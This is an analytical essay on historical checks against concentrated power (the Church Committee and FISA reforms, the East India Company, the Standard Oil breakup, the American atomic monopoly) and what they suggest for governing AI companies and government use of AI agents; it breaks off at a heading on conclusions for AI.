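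The Senate set up the Church Committee after the New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement. By then Hoover was dead and Nixon had resigned, so agencies had less reason to protect either man. The committee found that FBI headquarters held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and that the bureau had once listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It had investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years over supposed communist links, although a report in the first year had discounted them. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI ran more than 500,000 investigations of suspected subversives, but none led to a prosecution under the main laws it cited to justify them.

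| What exposed the abuse | Who had to act | Records | Time since it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media burglary, 1971 | Eight burglars, and editors willing to print stolen files | Memos in a branch office | 15 years for COINTELPRO |
| Resignations, October 1973 | Richardson and Ruckelshaus, then Congress | A public promise to the Senate, and the prosecutor's demand for the tapes | 16 months after the Watergate break-in |
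| White House tapes, 1973–74 | Butterfield, two prosecutors and the Supreme Court | Recordings since February 1971 | About two years for the cover-up |
| Church Committee, 1975–76 | Senators, their staff, and officials who handed over files | Memos and files at several agencies | 12 years for the King campaign, 28 for reading telegrams |

The oldest secret was that American cable companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) millions of private telegrams from 1947 until 1975. By contrast, Watergate was exposed exceptionally quickly because the case began with an arrest, the opposition party controlled Congress, and the president had recorded himself.

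The long-running programmes also left records, mostly because they involved so many people. Headquarters had to send instructions to dozens of field offices, which had to ask permission and report back. A few officials directing AI agents would have much less reason to write to one another. Replacing staff with AI could therefore remove the check that these records provided, even though hardly any of the staff refused an order.

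### What Congress changed

Between 1976 and 1978 Congress made four main changes:

- It limited FBI directors to one ten-year term.
- Each house set up a permanent intelligence committee.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) created a secret court whose judges must approve wiretaps inside the United States on suspected foreign agents.
- The Inspector General Act put independent auditors and investigators inside a dozen agencies. There are now more than 70 inspectors general, 36 of whom need Senate confirmation, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

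Attorney General Edward Levi also issued guidelines in 1976 that required the FBI to have specific facts before fully investigating a political group. The bureau's domestic security investigations fell from about 21,000 in mid-1973 to under 5,000 when the guidelines came out, and to about 600 six months later. Most of the drop came before the guidelines, which suggests that exposure had a large effect of its own.

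The term limit was designed to prevent another Hoover, and in that sense it has worked. No later director has stayed more than twelve years, and Robert Mueller stayed that long only because Congress gave him two extra years. But the limit doesn't stop a president from firing a director early, as Bill Clinton did in 1993 and Donald Trump did in 2017, and it does little about a director who is too obedient to the president.

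### The secret court and the disclosures of 2013

From 1979 to 2012 the FISA court received about 33,900 applications for surveillance and rejected 11, or roughly one in 3,000. Critics call the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the figure leaves out applications that were changed after the court questioned them, and that in one three-month period the court had required substantial changes to 24% of applications. Ordinary judges almost never reject wiretap applications either. A low rejection rate could also mean that officials don't bother to submit weak cases, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how well the court works.

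A better test is whether the applications were accurate. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general compared 25 of them with the FBI's supporting files and found errors or unsupported statements in every one, though the department later judged few of these important. The inspector general could find the mistakes because he had the files, whereas the judges had seen only the government's side.

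The reforms also failed to prevent surveillance on a much larger scale. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed the court to intercept some international communications, as The New York Times revealed in 2005. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The collection had gone on for nearly twelve years. The secret court had approved it for the last seven, and the intelligence committees knew about it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told the Senate committee in a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators knew this was false but couldn't say so without revealing secrets.

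An independent federal board concluded in 2014 that the programme had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation the board examined. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful and Congress ended it. Still, nobody has found anything since the 1970s quite like the long campaign to destroy King. The reforms seem to have done more to stop secret attacks on individuals than to stop agencies from collecting everyone's data.

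### Surveillance law and inspectors general in 2026

Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Officials can then search those communications for an American's name. CyberScoop reports that hundreds of thousands of these searches were improper. It also reports that supporters of a 2024 renewal cite 56 changes the renewal made in response.

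Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on further reform. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the court had already approved another year of surveillance, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November supporters hoped to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority could insist on changes. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a power, but in this case the surveillance continued after the law expired.

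Inspectors general are in worse shape. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, covers 13 Cabinet departments, and Trump has fired the inspectors general of 11 of them. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these departments' inspector general offices issued on average 15% fewer audits and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. Their staffs were 19% smaller in May 2026 than in December 2024. The report counts don't measure quality, so a few excellent investigations could matter more than the totals suggest. But in NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, 11 current and former employees said that some inspectors general were promoting the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' independence.

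The law gave the fired inspectors general little protection. It requires a president to give Congress notice and reasons 30 days before removing one. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken this law but declined to reinstate anyone, because losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

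Stronger protection against firing may now be unconstitutional. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court left the question of protection for several other kinds of official to later cases, but reasoned that anyone using executive power must answer to the president. An executive-branch watchdog therefore may not be able to count on keeping the job long enough to investigate the president.

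### Does power corrupt, or attract the corruptible?

Choosing officials more carefully would help if bad people seek power, but if power itself changes people, the limits have to work on everyone who holds it. Hoover's life fits both explanations. He had helped to organise mass arrests of suspected radicals before he became director, but he also opposed the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The presidents as a group are more informative, because they differed in party and character, yet all of their administrations used the agencies to get political information.

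Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving power to people at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made 162 students leaders, with either one or three followers, and let each leader choose how to divide real money. A leader with one follower could:

- leave the default split of 220 points for himself and 190 for the follower
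- give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20
- gain 50 points while the follower lost 60

Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and took a total of 180 from their followers. When there were three followers, they shared that loss. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that enriched him and left the group poorer.

| | One follower | Three followers |
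|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose an option that harmed the group. Some of the 168 leaders then received more followers and, later, the fourth option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice beforehand, 47% of those with low power and 19% of those with high power never made it in the later rounds. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power, which was stronger in people with more testosterone.

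The participants were business students at one Swiss university, playing anonymously with no risk of punishment. The fourth option also offered three times as much profit, so part of the effect may simply be temptation. With three followers, each lost only 20 points, which may have felt less harmful than taking 60 from one person. Random assignment still makes it hard to attribute the result to selfish people seeking the job.

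Evidence on who seeks power is mixed. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) that Indian students who cheated at a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). Selection probably matters in different directions in different countries, but the Swiss results suggest that selection alone isn't enough. Bendahan and colleagues varied how many options leaders had and how many people they could affect, and AI would increase both.

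### Records, insiders and technical staff

An AI agent that drafts orders, searches databases and sends instructions can log every step automatically. These logs could replace the paper trail that bureaucracies left behind. Longview Philanthropy has offered to fund work on classifying government chat logs and logs of AI agents' actions as official records, which agencies would have to keep.

Who holds the records matters as much as whether they exist. Hoover's secretary destroyed many of his personal files after his death, and one of Nixon's tapes has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. An outside body such as a court could hold a hash of each log, which is a short code computed from the log's contents. The code would no longer match if anyone changed a word, so the court could detect tampering without reading the log. It would need a copy of the log to recover anything an agency deleted.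 Officials could still avoid this check by using a private AI system for their worst requests, so the law would also have to forbid official work on systems that keep no logs.

Records are of little use if nobody knows to ask for them. Butterfield knew about the tapes because he helped manage the recording system. If AI agents take over such jobs, some people should still have the right to see what the agents do and a protected way to report it. If government AI can itself report illegal requests, as Longview proposes, some of the reports should go to Congress, since a president can fire an inspector general before the inspector reads them.

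Overseers also need people who understand the technology. In 2009 the NSA admitted to the FISA court that it had misdescribed its phone records programme for almost three years. It had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. The agency explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. The judges had no engineers to inspect it, and Congress had closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

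For AI, some of these experts should probably work for Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already employs scientists and engineers, and the president cannot fire its head at will. Its staff would need access to the systems themselves as well as the logs, because logs don't show what a system would do under different instructions.

### Could the logs become a new set of Hoover's files?

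Complete logs of government AI assistants, kept to expose abuse, would also be very useful to another Hoover. They would contain what citizens told a tax or benefits agency's assistant and what civil servants asked their own. A suspicious minister could search them for everyone who had asked about whistleblower protection or whether an order was legal, which could help identify the officials most likely to resist abuse. People who knew this would stop asking such questions.

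This objection rules out keeping everything in one searchable database, but it is much weaker against recording what senior officials order and what AI agents do on their behalf. A good rule would require complete records of those orders and actions, and far less about junior staff and the public. Longview suggests limiting what the logs may be used for and having judges control access. Outside auditors should also be able to see every search, as with police footage.

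These limits depend on the courts, and the FISA court's history gives reason to worry about judges who hear only from the government, so a lawyer representing the people in the logs should be able to oppose each request. A benefits office could delete most conversations once the time for appeals has passed, but an archive should keep senior officials' orders for decades. The arrangement for reading telegrams was 28 years old when the Senate began asking about it.

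## The East India Company as a private company that governed

The East India Company was a private business that acquired the powers of a state, whereas Hoover and Nixon misused powers that belonged to the state. Shareholders owned the company, and it was run from a small office in London. By the early nineteenth century it taxed and policed much of India with an army larger than Britain's. Parliament first seriously challenged its rule in 1767 and ended it in 1858.

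### From charter to conquest

Queen Elizabeth I granted the Company its charter on 31 December 1600. The charter gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, where other English subjects could trade only with their licence. The voyage took about five months each way. The Crown let the merchants make laws for their people overseas as long as these didn't conflict with England's.

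*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) lists the further powers that later kings gave the Company. From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. It took over Bombay in 1669 and could mint coins from 1677.

According to the National Army Museum, the Company's three armies, in Bengal, Bombay and Madras, began as a handful of guards at trading posts and started to grow only in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. At the time, the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, was breaking up, and provincial rulers such as the nawab of Bengal had become almost independent.

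In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it in January 1757 and defeated him at Plassey in June. Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but he had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting and became nawab afterwards. According to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, the historian William Dalrymple calls this a "palace coup" and says Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to carry it out. As in Dahomey and Ghana, a small force won because most of the other side's soldiers did not fight.

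The Company won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, with about 7,000 troops against nearly 40,000. The next year the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had twenty million subjects, an income of £5–6 million a year and 50,000 soldiers. He may have been exaggerating, but the British government took in only about £11 million a year.

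The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Most of the soldiers were Indians, known as sepoys. The University of Nottingham's *Rule and Resistance* puts the army at nearly 100,000 around 1800, while Dalrymple puts it at 200,000 in 1803, which he says was about twice the size of the British army. The Company's army eventually passed 250,000, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

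### Was it always a government?

Dalrymple describes how the East India Company turned from a trading company into a conqueror while the British state failed to control it. In a 2026 essay, reprinted by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, he writes that the Company answered only to its shareholders.

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a form of government long before Plassey. A review by Peers (2012) gives some of the book's examples. In 1687 the Company set up a town council in Madras with a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. By the late 1680s it was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal.

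Srivastava's account falls between the two. She studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She found that after the conquest of Bengal, the directors stopped treating their power as something the Crown lent them and began to treat it as their own right. In a 1698 petition they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they wrote only of rights.

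These records are weaker evidence for a change of mind than they look. The directors discussed their rights most in 1773, when Parliament was about to restrict them, and anyone in that position would have done the same. The Company's directors had also already written in 1689 that tax revenue "must make us a nation in India".

Stern seems right about the Company's ambitions, and Dalrymple about when it became dangerous. In the 1680s the Mughal empire was still strong enough to defeat the Company and make it beg for pardon. Seventy years later no Indian state could do that, and the Company faced far fewer limits on how it used the same charter. For AI, this suggests reviewing the powers governments have already given companies for convenience, because a company can use them very differently once it is richer or the state is weaker.

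### Parliament's attempts at control

In 1767 the prime minister, Lord Chatham, claimed that Bengal belonged to the Crown. The Company avoided the question by agreeing to pay the government £400,000 a year.

Three years later a famine killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people while the Company kept collecting taxes. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the Company had to recognise the state's ultimate authority over its territories, which a governor-general and a council of four would run. The directors also had to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and war. The directors said they would rather refuse the loan than accept these terms. Lord North, by then prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

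In 1782 the House of Commons called for the removal of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, over the imprisonment of the raja of Benares. The Company's directors agreed in August, then changed their minds in October because he was gaining ground in a war.

The India Act of 1784 forbade "schemes of conquest" and created a Board of Control, whose six government appointees were to supervise the Company's directors. Putting ministers in charge did not stop the wars. Some of the Company's largest conquests came afterwards, under Richard Wellesley, whom William Pitt's government had picked as governor-general and who served from 1798 to 1805.

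Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Hastings, whose trial opened in the House of Lords in 1788. Edward Thurlow, who presided, reportedly remarked that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned", and trying one man was a way around that problem. Hastings argued that the rights he had used in Benares came from Mughal law, not from any British act. Burke answered that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but the trial made the Company's conduct widely known. According to LSE Review of Books' *The Anarchy* (2020), Dalrymple thinks Burke accused the wrong man, though he doesn't dispute how badly the Company behaved in Bengal.

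Parliament controlled the Company more effectively through its charter. It renewed the charter for only twenty years at a time and took something away at each renewal, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. In 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India and declared the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's lands. In 1833 it ended the monopoly on Chinese tea, and the Company stopped trading altogether. The Company governed India for another 25 years, until the Crown took over its territory and army, and it shut down in 1874.

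| Harm | First response | Years | Later response | Years from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company army conquers Bengal, 1757 | Regulating Act, 1773 | 16 | Crown takes over the army, 1858 | 101 |
| Company gains Bengal's taxes, 1765 | Board of Control, 1784 | 19 | Crown takes over the taxes, 1858 | 93 |
| Famine in Bengal, 1770 | Regulating Act, 1773 | 3 | First official famine code, 1883 | 113 |
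| Raja of Benares imprisoned, 1781 | Hastings's trial opens, 1788 | 7 | None, as the Lords acquitted him | – |

The three-year gap after the famine gives Parliament too much credit, because it acted when the Company ran out of money.

### Why it took so long

A letter from London to India took ten months to get a reply, so the Company's officials in India could start a war and make peace before London knew about either.

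Members of Parliament also owned shares in the Company, about 40% of them according to Dalrymple. The World History Encyclopedia gives 23% for the 1770s, a figure that includes members who worked for the Company. Even 23% was enough to matter in a close vote. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* reports that North agreed with the investigators' recommendations but was influenced by members with large stakes in the Company.

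The government needed the Company's money too. The Company had promised it £400,000 a year, and Company stock was an important part of British public credit, so a collapse would have hurt many people with no connection to India. In 1773 Parliament passed a law to help the Company sell its surplus tea in America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

Parliament got most of its information from the Company's own papers and from men who had returned from India with fortunes or grudges. Even the directors knew too little. When the 1784 act required them to cut unnecessary posts, they admitted that they often couldn't find out what the posts were worth, and left the first decisions to Hastings.

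Distance no longer protects a company in this way, but rapid AI progress could. If AI began to improve itself as fast as Davidson and colleagues think possible, a regulator who took ten months to learn about a new system and respond would be in much the same position as the Company's directors. The other obstacles don't depend on such rapid progress. Legislators can own shares in AI companies, governments can come to depend on those companies, and outsiders know little about unreleased systems.

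### The soldiers who mutinied

In May 1857 sepoys in the Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Hundreds of thousands of people died before the British put it down. Parliament had debated the Company's rule for ninety years but ended it only after this revolt.

The Company had always needed many people to cooperate, but for a century this had given Indians little protection. Sepoys needed the pay, had no common leader and came from regions that had often fought one another. In 1857 the Bombay and Madras armies mostly stayed loyal, and soldiers from Punjab helped recapture Delhi. Still, the Company could not survive a mutiny in its largest army, a risk that a company with robot soldiers would not face.

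### The comparison with AI companies

The political scientist Allison Stanger argues that technology companies, especially AI companies, are repeating the Company's path much faster. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), she expects them to gain power by controlling information systems, turning critical infrastructure into a weapon, and using cryptocurrency to escape public accountability.

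Dalrymple's best example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to depend on it after Russia's 2022 invasion, and Musk declined to enable coverage near occupied Crimea, reportedly disrupting a Ukrainian drone attack. Musk made a military decision as a private owner, but he did so by withholding a service, whereas the East India Company could send an army.

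In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) concedes that today's companies lack the East India Company's economic and military power but thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater. In 2019, in a passage quoted by The New York Times, Dalrymple called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with the Company. He has since changed his mind, mainly because of the corporations' military work.

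AI companies also don't tax anyone or rule territory, and they operate inside strong states that can act against them quickly. In 2020, Jack Ma, a founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators, and within days they stopped a share sale by his payments company that would have raised over $30 billion. The East India Company was freest where the local state had collapsed, so the comparison with AI fits best in countries too weak to regulate or replace a foreign supplier.

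The historian Joshua Ehrlich is also wary of treating the Company as an early Google. In Ehrlich and Venkat's interview, *CASI Deep Dive*, he says the Company needed people to think its rule was legitimate, and promoted itself as a patron of learning. Critics got further by holding it to its promises than by dismissing them. AI companies publish many promises about safety and public benefit, so their critics have a similar opportunity. But Ehrlich's argument is about scholarship and education, and bringing the Company's army under public control took more than enlightened promises.

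### Could a company outgrow its state?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligent AI could dominate the world by sustaining faster economic growth than everyone else, or by inventing weapons as important as nuclear ones. A company could conceivably do the same within its own country, but it would first need to become much larger than any AI company is now.

Revenue is a better guide to a company's size relative to a national economy than market value, which reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Dalrymple's comparison of Nvidia's market value, over $5 trillion, with Germany's yearly output is therefore misleading. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026. At that rate it would take in about $463 billion a year, or 1.4% of US output of roughly $32 trillion. Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue was running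 at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, or less than 0.2% of US output. Even these percentages overstate the companies' shares of the US economy, because revenue includes the cost of what a company buys from other firms, which national output leaves out, and because both companies sell a lot abroad.

The East India Company was far larger relative to its home government than Nvidia or OpenAI is. By Clive's figures, its income was about half of the British government's. Nvidia's income is about 9% of US federal revenue, and OpenAI's is about 1%.

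Growth could change this. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it was a year earlier. If its revenue tripled every year while the US economy grew by 5%, including inflation, OpenAI's revenue would equal half of US output in about five and a half years. At 30% growth a year, that would take 27 years. No company this large has tripled its revenue every year for that long, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months. Only a company whose AI could do almost any work might keep growing so fast.

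Size alone would not enable a company to defy its government. In 1858 the Company had a bigger army than Britain's, yet it gave up India without a fight. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, under British courts, and its officers were mostly British and unlikely to fight their own country. An AI company's executives, data centres and bank accounts are also within reach of a government. The danger would be much greater if the company had weapons that no one else could control.

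It therefore seems sensible to forbid AI companies from owning weapons or keeping command of weapons they supply. Governments also need to know what the companies are building. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about their systems' abilities and how they use their computing power. Inspectors should be able to check this information, or governments will depend on the companies' own accounts, as Parliament did with the East India Company.

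Licences for the largest AI systems could also expire, as the Company's charter did. Twenty years would be far too long, but two or three might be reasonable. The renewals worked because Parliament was willing to remove a privilege each time, so a licence that a regulator renews automatically would add little.

### Breaking up Standard Oil

The United States dealt with its most powerful company of the late nineteenth century by splitting it. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil at its peak. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act, which banned monopolisation. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 companies. The order came 21 years after the act, which was slow but much quicker than Parliament had been with the East India Company.

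When the court divided the business, each shareholder received shares in all of the new companies, so the owners stayed the same. The companies' value soared, and Rockefeller became richer than before. The companies were slow to compete, partly because they shared owners and served different regions, but over the following decades they became more independent and did compete.

Hoffman (2026), in *The Robber Barons Are Back. Here's What We Should Do About It*, argues for more antitrust cases against technology companies and cites the government's win against Google. That case also shows how cautious courts can be. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google. Chesterman writes that only China has broken up its technology companies, citing Alibaba's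 division into six units, though these remained under one parent company.

An AI company would be easier to divide than Standard Oil was in one respect, because two successor companies could each keep a full copy of the same model, which is impossible with a refinery. A court would still have to divide the computers and staff, and separate the owners more thoroughly than in the 1911 breakup.

However, antitrust law may not apply to the most worrying case, in which a company pulls far ahead because its AI does better research. In the United States, a monopoly that comes from a better product is legal, so the company might have broken no law. Antitrust cases also take years. A break-up has risks too, since rival companies may cut corners on safety to stay ahead of one another. ThePrint adds that if no company monopolises AI, several will compete for power with one another and with the state,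 and this competition could be more intense. But several companies can expose one another's abuses, and none would have exclusive access to AI.

### Moving power to the state

Chesterman suggests that governments might one day nationalise AI companies if the companies' systems became essential to national security and regulation failed, much as Britain in effect nationalised the Company's rule in India. He sees no appetite for this yet. The case for nationalisation is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and that courts and legislatures have more power over officials than over private managers.

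In 1858 a minister answerable to the British Parliament replaced the Company's directors. Indians had no vote, so they gained little from the change. The same army and tax offices continued, and Dalrymple writes that the economic exploitation went on much as before. By the 1860s about a sixth of British India's revenue came from opium and other drugs, a business the Crown had taken over from the Company.

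Nationalising an AI company would likewise give its systems to a president or prime minister who already commands the army and the police. This could be more dangerous than leaving them in private hands, especially if that leader could make the systems personally loyal. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

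British politicians raised a similar objection in 1783, when Charles James Fox proposed to put the Company under seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents said this would let Fox's friends hand out all the jobs in India in exchange for political support at home. The House of Lords rejected the bill after the king made his opposition known. The India Act of 1784 left most appointments with the directors and gave the Board of Control the final say on policy.

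The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the Company for 35 years, drafted its petition to Parliament against the takeover. He argued that India was better off under two bodies that had to persuade each other than under one minister. He was defending his employer, and the arrangement had not prevented Wellesley's wars or the revolt of 1857. But it gave people outside the government some power over its decisions. In 1844 the directors dismissed the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, against the wishes of the cabinet. After 1858 only the government could remove a governor-general.

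## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

A government that took over the strongest AI systems might for a time have a weapon that no rival could match. The United States was in that position from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It did not use the bomb to rule other countries, and it could not even prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that summer. Within the United States, control of the bomb ended up with the president alone.

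### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The government kept the size of its arsenal secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Even President Harry Truman seems not to have learned how few bombs there were until April 1947.

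The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures. The official count is probably more reliable, since the department had the production records.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
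| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these bombs were hard to use. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, describes the new 1947 model as too large and heavy, with a weak tail and an overcomplicated firing mechanism. According to the historian David Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only specially altered B-29 bombers could carry it, one bomb per plane. The air force had altered 65 of them by 1947, according to SpeedReaders' *The Silverplate Bombers*, but Rosenberg found only about 30 in service in 1948, all based in New Mexico. The planes needed bases abroad to attack the Soviet Union and return.

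By the end of 1948 the air force had a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more bombs than the United States had that year. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial output by 30–40%. The committee also concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

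### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy, lists the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1947 the political scientist James Burnham called for subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that would make the Soviet Union accept international control or lose its atomic plants. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, also said the United States should threaten war.

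The government never came close to doing it, and there are at least four explanations.

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, when an attack would have been feeble. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after the war, so an attack would probably have led to the loss of Western Europe for a year or more. But the shortage doesn't explain why the United States didn't attack in 1952, when it had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50.

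War-weariness also mattered most at the start. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated to be sent home, and by mid-1947 the armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.6 million. Of the explanations, this one depends most on ordinary people's cooperation. War-weariness weakened after 1950, when public support for a preventive war began to grow.

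Poor American intelligence on the Soviet programme discouraged an attack. Planners didn't know where to aim, and they saw no hurry because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The timing of the debate supports this explanation, since *Newsweek* reported in February 1950, six months after the Soviet test, that members of Congress were discussing preventive war for the first time.

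The last explanation is moral aversion to starting wars, which *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon has released, calls probably the most important reason. Gentile writes that military leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because it went against the ideal of never striking first. The best evidence comes from April 1950, after the other reasons had weakened, when NSC-68, a secret policy paper for Truman, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. But NSC-68 also said that an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, so even this evidence doesn't isolate the moral motive.

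Ignorance and military weakness probably explain why nobody in government seriously prepared an attack before 1949. After that, the likely harm to Europe and moral aversion both held leaders back, and it isn't clear from the evidence which mattered more. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953 after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but Dwight Eisenhower was president by then.

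The bomb was also of little use as a threat. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to help in negotiations with the Soviet Union, found that it didn't, and by December 1945 was offering to discuss international control.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, asked a group of experts to design such controls. The group, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting fuel from power stations to bombs. It therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system broke down.

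Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American plan. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He made the plan tougher and left mining and refining to private companies. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative five days later.

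| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other atomic resources | A ban on making or using atomic bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | Ownership, licences and inspections by the new authority | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
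| Veto in the Security Council | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, even though it was the least important issue between them. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of the steps was a problem in both proposals. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it knew what the Soviet Union was building.

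Inspection was a deeper problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown their air force where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the plants were protected partly by the Americans not knowing their location. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off.

It is also doubtful that either side wanted a deal. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they could stay ahead for years. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, and that it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and a more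 accommodating leader replacing him. The American arsenal reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013).

### What people have concluded for AI

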